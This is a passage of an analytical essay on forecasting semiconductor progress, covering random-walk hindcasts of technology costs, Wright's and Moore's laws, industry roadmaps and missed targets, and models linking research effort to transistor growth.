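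The two models differ in how a trend responds to a disturbance. The industry always catches up after a bad year if the trend is a fixed line, whereas a bad year causes a level shift in a random walk. Neither model allows for a slope change, because μ is constant in both. Farmer and Lafond report that the random walk gives better forecasts on average, especially over short periods, so past disturbances to technology costs seem to have had lasting effects. This evidence is indirect, because most of their cost records are too short for the standard test of whether shocks persist.

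To forecast τ years ahead, they take the latest value of y and add τ times the estimated drift. The estimate comes from the last m yearly changes, and it is simply the total change over that period divided by m. The forecast can then go wrong in two ways. New shocks accumulate, which contributes K²τ to the expected squared error. The estimated drift is also off by a random amount with variance K²/m, and the forecast multiplies that mistake by τ, which contributes K²τ²/m. Together, the expected squared error is

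K² × (τ + τ²/m).

Error in the drift makes up the larger part of the forecast error once the forecast horizon τ is longer than the record m. If K also has to be estimated from a short record, the expected squared error, in units of the estimated K², grows by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 when m is 5.

### The hindcasts

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which means forecasting from the data available in a past year and comparing the forecast with what happened. They began with 66 technologies, including transistors, beer and solar panels, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For every possible starting year, they estimated the drift and noise from only six years of data and forecast each later year up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the technology's estimated noise so that they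 could pool the errors from all the technologies.

The errors grew with the horizon in about the way the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because shocks come in runs, with one unusually good year tending to follow another. Farmer and Lafond therefore let each year's change include a fraction θ of the previous year's shock. With θ at 0.63, the predicted errors were close to the actual ones at nearly all twenty horizons. A shock that raises the logarithm of cost by 0.10 this year then raises it by another 0.063 next year, and the whole 0.163 is permanent, so progress falls further behind its earlier trend instead of catching up.

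The value of θ is uncertain. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it matched the errors, but the average of their estimates for individual technologies is only about 0.25. Some of the correlation may also come from the use of yearly averages for many of the figures, since averaging makes neighboring years look more alike than they were.

Using longer records reduced the errors. As the record length m rose from 4 to 16, accuracy improved about as much as it would if each technology's drift were constant. If rates of progress had changed a lot, older data would have made the forecasts less accurate, so the rates in this sample were fairly stable. Costs did fall slightly more slowly than predicted at long horizons, but the bias was statistically detectable only beyond 11 years, where few technologies had enough data.

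The method also compares well with expert opinion. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections, made with large energy models, of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6 percent a year, and none reached 6 percent. Costs actually fell by 15 percent a year. A forecast published in 2010 that extended the historical relationship between solar costs and production was far more accurate.

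### Forecasting ten years ahead

The table applies the formula, with θ set to 0.63, to the drift and noise that Farmer and Lafond estimated from each technology's full record. Prices are adjusted for inflation and shown as multiples of the starting price. The last column converts the band into years of normal progress.

| Technology | Drift μ | Noise K | Median forecast | 95 percent band | Early or late by up to |
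|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor | −0.50 | 0.24 | 1/148 | 1/1,400 to 1/16 | 4.5 years |
| DRAM | −0.45 | 0.38 | 1/90 | 1/3,200 to 1/2.5 | 8 years |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.09 to 1.5 | 14 years |
| Milk | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.82 | about 0.7 to 1.0 | 9 years |

The transistor record covers 38 years, so m is 37. A drift of −0.50 means the price falls by 39 percent a year, or by a factor of e^5 (about 148) over ten years. The basic formula gives a typical error of 0.24 × √(10 + 100/37) = 0.86 in the logarithm of price. Correlated shocks increase the squared error by a factor of about 1.8 at this horizon, which raises the typical error to 1.15. The 95 percent band therefore extends 1.96 × 1.15 = 2.25 in each direction, which is a factor of about 9.5 in price. At a drift of 0.50 a year, an error of 2.25 equals four and a half years of progress.

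Milk has by far the narrowest forecast band, but its price changes so slowly that even a small error equals nine years of progress. Solar module prices fall faster than milk prices but are still hard to forecast, since their band includes prices higher than today's.

These bands are wide enough that a large intervention could go undetected. If a policy cut the drift for transistors from −0.50 to −0.30 a year, the logarithm of price after ten years would be 2.0 above the forecast, which is still inside the band. A 40 percent loss in the rate of progress could therefore be mistaken for chance. In the noisier DRAM series, the drift could go from −0.45 to −0.10 and prices would still stay inside the band. Even the nearly flat Korean memory prices of 2011 to 2016 would fall just inside the band for a five-year forecast. A statistician looking only at prices could easily miss a substantial slowdown,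 so the absence of obvious breaks in a price chart is poor evidence that past disturbances had no effect.

Transistor prices fell unusually steadily for a technology that improved so fast. Across the 53 technologies, the noise K is roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this relationship, but suggest that faster progress may involve riskier investments. The fitted line predicts noise of 0.40 for transistors, but the actual figure is 0.24. An industry working to a common schedule might produce such steadiness, as the coordination hypothesis holds, but averaging over many kinds of chip might also produce it.

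### Wright's law

Moore's law in this general form makes cost depend only on the date. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aircraft production, makes it depend on how many units manufacturers have made so far. If Z is cumulative production and a and b are constants, then

cost = a × Z^(−b).

Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies unit cost by 2^(−b), so the cost falls by a fixed percentage. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates b at 0.85 for transistors, so each doubling lowers their cost by about 45 percent. The reduction is 38 percent for DRAM and 23 percent for solar modules.

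Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, had already compared these laws and four others by hindcasting on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's was close behind. Accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. A rule based on yearly instead of cumulative output did only slightly worse over short periods, which suggests that the size of current production matters as well as accumulated experience.

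The most informative failure was a formula by the economist William Nordhaus that includes both time and cumulative production, and so should have been the best way to separate progress that comes with time from progress that comes with experience. It fitted past data well, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from their comparison. They took this as a sign of how hard it is to separate the two effects.

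Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison on 51 technologies with the random-walk method. For Wright's law, they replaced the constant drift with −b times each year's growth in the logarithm of cumulative production. They used the actual figures for later production, which a real forecaster would not have. Even with this advantage, Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's law. The two laws' forecasts usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

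The explanation is a piece of algebra by the economist Devendra Sahal. Suppose that cost falls exponentially at rate c and cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g:

cost = p₀ × e^(−ct) and Z = Z₀ × e^(gt).

The second equation gives e^t = (Z/Z₀)^(1/g). Substituting this into the first gives

cost = p₀ × (Z/Z₀)^(−c/g),

which is Wright's law with b = c/g. Either law then implies the other, and no amount of such data can show which one describes the cause. Real chips come close to this case. For transistors, c is 0.498 and g is 0.582, so Sahal's formula predicts that b should be 0.86, and the direct estimate is 0.85. For DRAM the prediction is 0.70 and the estimate 0.68.

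Telling the laws apart would require production whose growth rate varied a lot. Yearly output did fluctuate, but adding it up over many years smooths the fluctuations. For DRAM, the standard deviation of the yearly growth rate was 0.25 for annual output but only 0.13 for cumulative output. Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that their database has too few cases where production departed from exponential growth.

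The same algebra applies to anything else that grew exponentially. If research spending had grown at a steady rate s, cost would also have followed a power law in research spending, with exponent −c/s. A close fit between cost and time is therefore no evidence against the effort hypothesis.

### What happens if production is held back

The two laws make very different predictions if production departs from its trend. Suppose an agreement held the yearly output of transistors at its present level for ten years. Moore's law would still predict a price of 1/148 of today's. Under Wright's law, cumulative production would grow by a factor of roughly 7 instead of the usual 340, and the price would fall only to about a fifth of today's. The yearly price drop would shrink from around 30 percent at first to around 7 percent by the tenth year. If production stopped altogether, Wright's law would predict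 no further progress.

The predicted slowdown also depends on what the agreement limits. Under a cap on wafers or factories, makers could still produce more transistors by packing them more densely. Wright's law would then predict a smaller slowdown if production is measured in transistors than if it is measured in wafers, and the historical data don't show which unit is right.

A close fit to Wright's law does not show that production causes costs to fall. Lower costs also increase production, because cheaper chips sell in greater numbers. *A critical assessment of learning curves for solar and wind power technologies* argues that costs can also fall for reasons unrelated to current output. Lafond and colleagues mention research by Funk and Magee on technologies that improved a great deal before anyone had made many of them. However, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), a study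 of American military production in the Second World War, attributes roughly equal shares of the decline in costs to experience and the passage of time.

More recent evidence comes from technologies whose production has stopped accelerating. In *The paradox of faster learning and slower cost reduction as technologies mature*, Wang, Jakhmola and colleagues divided each technology's history into phases of growth. When growth went from accelerating to steady, costs began to fall faster per year in only 6 of 19 cases, but the reduction per doubling of production rose in 10 of 17. This is roughly what we would expect if progress depended partly on production and partly on time, since slower doublings leave more time for other improvements. The samples are too small to be strong evidence, and all but two of the cases are national records, which may miss what a country learned from production elsewhere.

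### Selection and structural breaks

The technologies in these tests are not typical. According to Way and colleagues, the vast majority of technologies have had roughly constant costs after inflation, and only a select group has improved exponentially. Our World in Data gives bicycles, fridges and coal power plants as examples of products that don't follow Wright's law. Researchers are more likely to collect and publish long cost records for technologies that did well, and Lafond and colleagues warn that their sample is probably strongly biased because it comes from published experience curves.

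Farmer and Lafond also dropped 13 of their 66 technologies for not improving clearly enough. One of these was nuclear power, whose cost rose by about 14 percent a year in their data. They judged improvement from each technology's full record, which a forecaster in the past could not have seen. A technology that improved for ten years and then got worse could therefore be excluded, even though a trend forecast would have been wrong about it. The results show how well extrapolation works for technologies that turned out to keep improving, but a forecaster doesn't know in advance which ones those will be.

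The sample is also mostly chemicals and metals, which make up 39 of the 53 technologies. Only four are electronic hardware. Much of the chemical data ends by 1972 because it comes from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published that year. It therefore misses the 1973 oil crisis, which sharply raised the cost of raw materials for many of those chemicals. The transistor prices probably come from Moore's 2006 retrospective, which is among the database's sources. If so, they end before the slowdown that began around 2012, and the hindcasts did not test whether the method would have predicted prices accurately during it.

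*Metric selection bias* points out that people study Moore's law because it was such an extraordinary achievement, so it isn't a random sample of the possible measures of progress. A trend chosen for its exceptional past is likely to have had some good luck, so its future will probably be somewhat less exceptional even if nobody interferes.

Several technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data had sudden changes of trend, and the hindcasts include the resulting errors. Farmer and Lafond conclude that such breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. That is a fair conclusion about the average technology over the period they studied, but it doesn't give the odds of a break in a particular technology that is about to reach a physical limit or face an export ban.

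If a technology with the drift and noise of transistor prices stopped improving for twenty years, its price would end up more than five standard errors from the forecast. The model would give this a few chances in a million at most. Yet clock speeds have stayed roughly flat for about that long, because leakage held them back in every year after 2004. Its effect did not cancel out over two decades, as random yearly shocks mostly would. A forecaster who had only the speeds recorded up to 2003 would have had little reason to expect the stall, but an engineer who understood leakage could have predicted it.

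## Historical records: whether the industry made its own forecast come true

The industry's own history gives some idea of why chips improved so steadily, which price data cannot show. Moore, Mead and several historians think the forecast caused part of the progress it predicted, because companies planned around it. There is good evidence for this from the 1990s, when the industry published schedules and suppliers worked to them. But this idea does not explain the first fifteen years or so well, because the trend was already running and hardly anyone planned around the forecast. The industry also later missed some of its published targets by a wide margin, either because of physical limits or because nobody wanted to pay to meet them.

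### One name for several laws

Moore's Law has a good record partly because its meaning changed. In 1965 Moore wrote about the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component. By 1975 he was plotting the most complex chips. In the late 1970s memory chips came to dominate the charts because they packed transistors more densely than processors did. By the 1990s people were also applying the name to processor speed.

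These changes followed shifts in the industry. In 1965, chips competed with circuits wired from separate parts, so cost mattered most. Ten years later, memory chips and microprocessors did jobs that separate parts could not practically do, and the main question had become how much engineers could fit on a chip.

Moore's 1975 revision made the slowdown look like a success for the law, because he had announced a slower pace in advance. He knew about Intel's unreleased charge-coupled memories, so he could forecast a slowdown before outsiders saw any sign of one. Those memories failed, which brought the slowdown forward by about five years. Chips therefore ended up with fewer components than he had forecast, but he was right about the new rate.

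Even the 1965 forecast may have been less accurate than it seemed. Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, points out that the chip Moore used to confirm it, one of the charge-coupled memories, held 16,384 bits. Moore plotted the chip at about 32,000 components but used 64,000 in his calculations. Intel's first 64-kilobit memory came out in 1979. If 32,000 is right, the industry was only one doubling short after ten years, so the forecast was still good. But Moore had attributed to cleverness all the growth that larger chips and finer lines didn't explain, so cleverness's contribution would shrink from a factor of 100 to a factor of 50.

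Moore's chart also had no chips between 1965 and 1968. He explained in 1979 that no product of those years came close to what fabs could make. Packages had too few connections, and companies could not work out which complex chips would sell in large numbers. He wrote that the industry never really solved these problems but got around them with calculators and memory chips, which sold in volume and were fairly easy to design. Actual chips fell below the trend for a few years but could later catch up because manufacturing had kept improving while designers were stuck.

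In 1977 Robert Noyce, Intel's other founder, reprinted the chart in *Science* and *Scientific American* without explaining that it left out ordinary chips. Readers saw almost twenty years of unbroken growth. These articles, which other writers copied widely, probably did a lot to make the law famous.

Tuomi also tested the later record by plotting every Intel processor up to about 2000. The number of transistors doubled roughly every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 386 processor of the 1980s, and every 54 months within the Pentium families of the 1990s. Some jumps had little to do with better manufacturing. In 1998 Intel's Celeron went from 7.5 million transistors to 19 million within a couple of months because Intel moved extra memory onto the chip. The date assigned to a chip can also vary. A 16-kilobit DRAM could be dated to 1976, when it became available, or to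 1983, when it sold in the largest numbers. A count that doubles every two years grows by a factor of 11 between those dates.

Tuomi's conclusion that Moore's law was never valid goes too far. By his count, Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors, and the Pentium 4 of 2000 had 42 million. Doubling every 18 months would have given 1.5 billion, which is far too many, but doubling every two years would have given 52 million, which is close. The growth rates he finds within processor families are slow partly because he fitted a separate line to each family, which leaves out the jumps between families. The long-run trend was real, although progress was much less regular than the popular charts suggest.

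### Competition with Japan

Moore later said he doubted that anybody had planned a business around his 1975 forecast. If he was right, belief in the law cannot explain the growth up to 1975. After that, foreign competition probably did more than belief to keep up the pace.

By the late 1970s the industry had settled on a few standard products and processes, which made it easier for newcomers to enter. DRAM was an obvious target, because one company's memory chips could replace another's and customers mostly chose on price. After a joint research program with their government, Japanese companies held three-quarters of the world DRAM market by 1983.

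Japanese makers won the DRAM market with the 64-kilobit chip. They improved their existing 16-kilobit designs and reached the market almost two years before most American makers, who had tried to get ahead by using techniques meant for the 256-kilobit generation and run into delays. Motorola and Texas Instruments kept up only by quickly redesigning their chips at enormous cost. If American makers had still been the only suppliers, 64-kilobit chips would probably have come late. As it was, DRAM density doubled about every 26 months from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s.

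This account doesn't require any company to believe in Moore's law. Making more chips lowers the cost of each one, so the first company to reach the market can undercut those that come later. Skipping ahead is also risky, because a company that tries it may be late with the current generation. This competition protects the frontier from one country's mistakes as long as companies elsewhere make different ones, but it offers less protection against a problem they all share.

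### How a shared schedule can fulfill itself

A forecast can also steady progress because companies use it to judge what to expect of one another. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, a 1996 book of essays on the sociology of technology, gives an example from supercomputers. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, people in the field broadly agreed on how fast speeds would rise, for example tenfold every five years. The designer of the ETA10 told MacKenzie that he had decided it must be ten times as fast as its predecessor. A chip expert had told the designer to expect a fourfold gain from faster components, so he planned to get the remaining factor of 2.5 by using several processors at once.

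The shared estimate both encouraged and limited designers' ambition. A faster machine would have been riskier and more expensive, and few supercomputers sold for more than $20 million, so designers aimed for the expected speed and no higher. MacKenzie calls such a trend an institution. It continues because people have built it into their calculations and routines, and because many of them have an interest in its continuing. He doesn't think every prophecy fulfills itself, since many technological forecasts fail and the material world limits which trends people can keep going.

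The belief that a trend can't be stopped can sustain it, even among people who dislike it. In MacKenzie's example, some people thought that more accurate missiles were dangerous because they made a nuclear first strike more attractive, but they didn't oppose the improvements because they assumed that nobody could stop them. The same could happen with chips. If everyone believes that Moore's law cannot be slowed, nobody will try to slow it, and its long survival will seem to confirm the belief.

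The historian Cyrus Mody explains in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* why chip companies in particular need a common target. Fairchild and Intel kept their researchers close to the factory floor and left basic research to others. As more chipmakers copied them, long-range research moved to equipment makers, universities, consortia and governments. A change to one manufacturing step affects the steps before and after it, so these groups depend on one another, but they cannot fully see one another's work. With a common target, each group knows what to aim for. Mody adds that even the heads of chip companies feel locked in, because they believe their partners and competitors are.

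A simplified case shows how an expected date can become the real one. Suppose a new node needs a printing machine, a light-sensitive coating and a new wafer-cleaning process, each from a different company, and can start only when the last of them is ready. Everyone expects 2010. A coating maker that finishes in 2009 has spent its money a year early and has no customers. One that finishes in 2011 delays everybody and may lose the business to a rival. Its best plan is therefore to be ready in 2010, but it would have been to be ready in 2011 if everyone had expected that instead. The same is true of any date that engineers can meet, unless it is so late that some group of companies would profit by going ahead without the rest.

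The same dependence makes a schedule fragile. If ten suppliers each have a 90 percent chance of being on time, and their delays are unrelated, the chance that all ten are on time is only about 35 percent. To keep to its dates, the industry has to find likely gaps years ahead and pay for alternatives.

Lécuyer's *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* gives the best account of who promoted the schedule and why. Its sources include Moore's own papers, speeches by Andrew Grove, who ran Intel for many years, and interviews with engineers in the United States and Japan. According to Lécuyer, Moore used the law against rival chipmakers as well as to drive innovation and sell chips. It would have helped with sales because a customer who trusted the forecast could start designing a product around a chip that did not exist yet. Lécuyer thinks Intel's skillful management of the roadmaps helped it dominate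 the industry until the mid-2010s.

This is strong evidence that Intel wanted other companies to follow the schedule and gained from it. It is weaker evidence that the schedule made chips improve faster, because a leading company could benefit from a common timetable at almost any pace.

Tuomi denies that the law drove the industry. He argues that the supply of technology set the pace, because for decades chipmakers could sell nearly anything they learned to make. The microprocessor let them sell one design to many customers, who paid for most of the work of making it into a useful product. That could explain a lot of growth without any belief in a law. But Tuomi mainly criticizes the popular version of the law, and suppliers worked to more specific forecasts. The international roadmap of 2001 defined Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months and stated that the industry would stay on that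 trend, but its near-term forecasts for processors assumed a doubling every three years. A toolmaker deciding when to have a machine ready would have used those detailed forecasts instead of the 18-month figure.

### Trends that began before anyone noticed

Kelly's main objection to the self-fulfilling prophecy is that trends start before anyone can believe in them. This holds for Moore's law, since Moore's data began in 1959, six years before he published. In The Technium, Kelly adds the case of DNA sequencing. When the biophysicist Rob Carlson first published curves showing that its cost was falling exponentially, reviewers replied that they knew of no evidence for this.

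Kelly also notes that the power of processors doubled about every 21 months and the density of memory chips about every 16, although both had the same investors, the same kind of engineers and much the same expectations behind them. He concludes that the difference must come from the technologies. This is a fair argument against belief as the only cause, but it doesn't rule out coordination, because a roadmap can set a different target for each kind of chip.

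Mark Kryder of the disk-drive maker Seagate offered Kelly a simpler explanation. A company needs a year or two to take an improvement from idea to market, and in that time engineers can usually double performance but rarely multiply it by five or ten. Many products would then double in performance every year or two without anyone planning it. Kelly replies that engineers work much the same way in fields where nothing improves exponentially, so something about the technology must also allow repeated doubling. The two explanations are compatible, because physics could determine whether doubling is possible and the length of a development project could determine how often it happens.

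In *Progression of the Inevitable*, a 2009 essay in The Technium, Kelly goes further and asserts that trends of progress "don't waver despite attempts to shift them", citing Moore's law as evidence. But nobody had seriously attempted to slow Moore's law, and the essay includes a clear case of a trend that did shift. The cost of communications in the United States halved every 79 months until deregulation in about 1993, then every 12 months with optical fiber in place and competition allowed.

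Kelly's other evidence is that several people often make the same invention independently. Historians have counted 23 inventors of the light bulb before Edison, for example. This is good evidence that losing one inventor seldom matters, but poor evidence about what happens when everyone loses funding or faces the same ban, because independent inventors usually had similar knowledge, tools and markets. One of Kelly's own examples shows how much markets matter. Two physicists at a Westinghouse laboratory in Paris invented a transistor two months after Bell Labs did, but Westinghouse closed the laboratory because it expected no demand for transistors in France. Work continued in the United States, where there was a market.

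Different parts of the trend may also have had different causes. The Shape of Code's *Moore's law was a socially constructed project* (2022) argues that transistors would have kept shrinking for economic reasons even without a common project, but that design costs would have stopped chips from getting more complex. Moore estimated in 1979 that design costs were doubling every two years, while manufacturing costs hardly depended on complexity. The Shape of Code estimates that chips would have stopped at around 150,000 transistors in the early 1980s without the design software that companies began to create that decade.

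### The roadmaps

Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* describes how the forecast gradually became a target. Mead took Moore's latest plots to universities, electronics companies and the military. The industry grew more confident in the trend after new data points landed where expected, and at some point companies began to treat the curve as the pace they had to meet.

The industry made the target official in the 1990s. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, set up a committee for a national roadmap in 1992. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Issue of ITRS*, organizations from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined in 1997, and the first International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors followed in 1998. The roadmap covered up to 15 years ahead, and its committees revised the whole document every two years.

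A roadmap gave suppliers much more detail than Moore's law did. The Technium reports that Raj Gupta, head of the materials company Rohm and Haas, described receiving both the performance that new materials had to reach and the date by which chipmakers needed it. Companies could also use the law to anticipate their competitors. *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"* (Schaller, 1996) quotes one observer's advice to assume that the competition will have double today's processing power in 18 months. Moore said the same year that everyone in the industry knew they would fall behind if they left the curve, and concluded, "So it sort of drives itself."

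The Semiconductor Industry Association's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors Examines Next 15 Years of Chip Innovation* announced the roadmap's final edition in July 2016. Semiconductor Digest's *The Last Technology Roadmap* notes that this edition came after many delays, when only a few companies were still developing new manufacturing technology. A public schedule is most useful to many companies that cannot see one another's plans. Three or four chipmakers can talk to their suppliers directly, and they have good reason to keep their plans secret from one another.

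Paolo Gargini, who chaired the successor roadmap, gave a different reason for the change. He said in Semiconductor Digest's *New roadmap, new strategy* that the electronics industry's needs had outgrown those of chipmakers. The new roadmap, which covers whole systems as well as chips, began in May 2016 under IEEE, an association of engineers. IEEE's *IRDS Roadmap* lists editions up to an update for 2025.

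The end of the old roadmap is a small test of whether progress at the frontier depended on it. New nodes kept arriving every two or three years, so by 2016 the roadmap evidently wasn't necessary. This doesn't show that coordination was unnecessary, because TSMC and its suppliers still had to agree on dates, and each node was bringing less improvement than before. The roadmap may also have mattered more in the 1990s, when the interval between nodes fell from three years to two.

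### Targets the industry missed

Targets that the industry met are weak evidence that the roadmap worked, and the large misses are more informative. The committees chose goals they thought engineers could reach, and they could move a date in the next edition if it began to look wrong.

| Target | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | About 6.7 gigahertz in 2007 and 29 in 2016 (2001 roadmap) | About 4 gigahertz in 2016 |
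| Larger wafers | First 450-millimeter production line in 2012 | Still 300 millimeters in 2026 |
| EUV lithography | Leading candidate for nodes due between 2007 and 2010 | Volume production from 2018–2019 |
| Limit to conventional shrinking | 2021 (final roadmap) | Smaller nodes in 2023 and 2025, with some features barely shrinking |

The clock-speed forecast was too high by a factor of seven because the committees had extended a trend that current leakage was about to end. Every chipmaker would have liked to meet the target, but their shared expectations did not make it possible.

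Larger wafers were physically possible. A 450-millimeter wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 300-millimeter one, so it was expected to make chips cheaper. The industry had long expected larger wafers. *Looking to the Future*, a commentary on the last roadmap, mentions an earlier forecast of wafers up to 400 millimeters across for about 2016. In 2008 Intel, Samsung and TSMC jointly announced that they wanted a 450-millimeter pilot line by 2012. But ASML, the main maker of lithography machines, suspended its work on the larger size in 2013, and the project gradually ended.

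The likely reason is that toolmakers would have had to redesign nearly every machine in the fab, and chipmakers would then have needed fewer machines for the same output. A shared date works when each company does best by being ready on time. Here a toolmaker could lose money by being ready, and even three of the world's largest chipmakers could not get the industry to meet the date. This is the clearest evidence against the idea that powerful backers are enough to make a schedule come true.

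Extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV) can print finer patterns than the deep ultraviolet lithography (DUV) that fabs used before it, because its light has a much shorter wavelength, 13.5 nanometers instead of 193. When the last roadmap appeared, *Farewell to the ITRS semiconductor roadmap* (Flaherty, 2016) still listed EUV among the major challenges ahead. Samsung and TSMC put it into volume production in 2018 and 2019, about ten years later than planned.

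While EUV was delayed, chipmakers kept using DUV and printed the finest layers in several passes, each with part of the pattern. The extra steps made wafers more expensive, which helps explain why Intel's processing costs rose faster after 2012. The industry still kept close to its node dates for several years, so the delay mostly raised costs. The coordination hypothesis predicts this response to a moderate disturbance. A chart of node dates can therefore hide a serious setback that shows up in the cost of each wafer.

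The last forecast in the table was too pessimistic. According to HPCwire, the final roadmap forecast that conventional shrinking would stop being economical in 2021. Chipmakers have introduced smaller nodes since, but with less improvement at each, so the forecast was partly right. If belief alone kept the trend going, an official forecast of its end should have weakened it. In The Technium, Kelly imagines people trying to stop Moore's law by announcing that it is over. He thinks they would fail because a single company that kept going would force the others to follow. The final roadmap is only a weak test of this, since it also forecast that Moore's law would continue by other means. IBM scientists made a blunter prediction in 1978, that the law had ten years left. They repeated it in 1988, and chips kept improving both times.

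## Economic studies: how the trend depends on research effort and demand

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the chip industry had to increase its research about 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 to keep transistor counts doubling every two years. This is the best-known evidence for the effort hypothesis. If research caused the progress, chips would have improved much more slowly had research budgets stayed at their 1971 level. Production and competition may also affect the pace, but there is less evidence of their effect on chips.

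### Counting the research

For the 2017 working-paper version, Bloom and colleagues collected the research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 makers of chipmaking equipment from around the world. They divided each year's total by the average income of American men with a college degree to get the number of skilled workers the money could have hired, which they call the effective number of researchers. Adjusting only for consumer prices would have counted a rise in researchers' pay as extra research.

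Many of these companies also did research unrelated to Moore's law, so Bloom and colleagues tried several ways of excluding it. One was to scale each company's research by the share of its patents that were in semiconductors. At Intel, that share fell from 75 percent in 1970 to 8 percent in 2010.

| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18-fold |
| Share matching each company's semiconductor patents | 8-fold |
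| The same, with conglomerates and newer specialists such as memory makers at half weight | 11-fold |
| All research at chip companies, with the same groups at half weight | 26-fold |
| Intel alone, by share of patents | 347-fold |

The figure for Intel mostly reflects the company's own growth. Intel was three years old in 1971 and did 0.4 percent of the industry's research.

Bloom and colleagues assumed, rather than measured year by year, that transistor counts grew at a constant 35 percent a year, compounded continuously, which doubles the count every two years. Because growth is held constant, research productivity, meaning growth per researcher, falls at the same rate as research effort rises. That rate was 6.8 percent a year, so productivity halved about every ten years, and each doubling of the transistor count took roughly 15 percent more research than the one before.

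Bloom and colleagues' estimate of the fall in research productivity would be too high if their early data missed companies that later disappeared. They included Fairchild and National Semiconductor to reduce this error, but acknowledge that some may remain. However, if transistor growth has slowed, research productivity has fallen even further than they estimate.

### A model of effort and growth

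The model behind these figures makes the growth rate depend on research and on how far the technology has already come:

growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S.

Here A is the number of transistors on a chip, S is the effective number of researchers, and α is a constant that sets the scale. The parameter β measures how much harder progress gets as chips improve. If β were 0, each researcher would raise the transistor count by the same percentage every year, however advanced chips had become. If β were 1, each would add the same number of transistors every year.

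For growth to stay constant, S has to grow β times as fast as A to offset the fall in A^(−β). With A growing at 35 percent a year and effort at about 7 percent, β is 7/35, or 0.2. Among the fields that Bloom and colleagues summarize this way, only one measure of cotton yields, where research became more productive, has a lower value. They estimate 3.4 for the whole US economy. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because effort grew so fast, and they suggest that effort grew because so many industries wanted better chips.

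To see what would happen on a different path of research, let g be today's growth rate and let R be all the research done over the coming period, measured in years of today's effort. Multiplying the equation by A^β and adding up over time gives

later A / today's A = (1 + β × g × R)^(1/β).

If effort stays constant for ten years, R is 10 and β × g × R is 0.7. The transistor count then grows by a factor of 1.7^5, or about 14. The table compares this with effort that keeps growing at 7 percent a year and with effort that immediately falls by half and stays there.

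| Research effort over ten years | R | Growth in transistor count | Doubling time at the end | Delay behind the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing | 14.5 | 33-fold | 2.0 years | None |
| Frozen | 10 | 14-fold | 3.4 years | 2.4 years |
| Halved | 5 | 4.5-fold | 5.3 years | 5.7 years |

Freezing research effort does not change the growth rate at first, because the first year's research is as large as before. The growth rate then falls for as long as the freeze lasts. Halving research effort immediately halves the growth rate, which then keeps falling.

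In this model, if the industry halved its research once and then went back to increasing it by 7 percent a year, the growth rate would eventually recover. Chips would end up about ten years behind the old trend, though the full gap would take decades to open. A one-time cut in effort therefore causes a level shift, and only a lasting change in how fast effort grows causes a permanent slope change. A one-time increase also causes only a level shift, so a single large subsidy would not permanently raise the growth rate.

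The delays depend mainly on how fast research effort must grow to sustain the trend. If it must grow 4.8 percent a year, the rate behind the 8-fold estimate, freezing effort for ten years delays the trend by 1.8 years. At 7.6 percent, the rate behind the 26-fold estimate, the delay is 2.6 years. Halving effort delays the trend by 5.5 to 5.8 years across these growth rates. So the disagreement about which research to count makes little difference to the delays.

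The starting growth rate hardly affects the delay but greatly affects the number of transistors lost. The industry now expects logic density to double only about every seven years. If keeping even that pace takes the same 7 percent growth in effort, then in the model a ten-year freeze again causes a delay of 2.4 years, but it leaves density only 22 percent below the trend. At the old pace, the transistor count would end up 57 percent below the trend.

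Researchers also duplicate one another's work, so half as many of them may produce more than half as much progress. Bloom and colleagues allow for this by replacing S with S^λ. In their check λ is 0.75, so halving effort cuts the growth rate by only 40 percent at first. The delay after ten years is then 4.8 years instead of 5.7, and a freeze causes a delay of 1.9 years.

The model also assumes that research improves chips immediately. If research took six years to reach the market, about as long as a new node takes at TSMC, a freeze that began today would put chips only about half a year behind after ten years, and halving effort would put them about two years behind. Neither delay would stand out from the chance errors in a ten-year price forecast, so people might conclude that research cuts had done no harm when most of the harm was still to come.

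### Objections to the measure

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object that the result depends on what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues define ideas so that a constant flow of them produces constant percentage growth. If an idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research became about 64,000 times more productive between 1971 and 2014, because the number of transistors added to a chip each year grew more than a million-fold while research effort grew 18-fold.

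In their reply, which Guzey and colleagues published with their essay, Bloom and colleagues agree that ideas have no natural unit and say this is why they study exponential growth. That is a good answer for Moore's law, which is about doublings. Even the critics accept that the definition of an idea doesn't matter if the question is whether a constant number of researchers can keep up exponential growth. The definition clearly does matter for the paper's title, which covers more than the chip data can show.

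Equitable Growth's short commentary *Must-Read* questions why anyone should be surprised by the extra effort, since going from 32 million to 64 million times the density of 1970 is a very different task from the first doubling. This isn't really an objection to the model, because β describes how the task changes.

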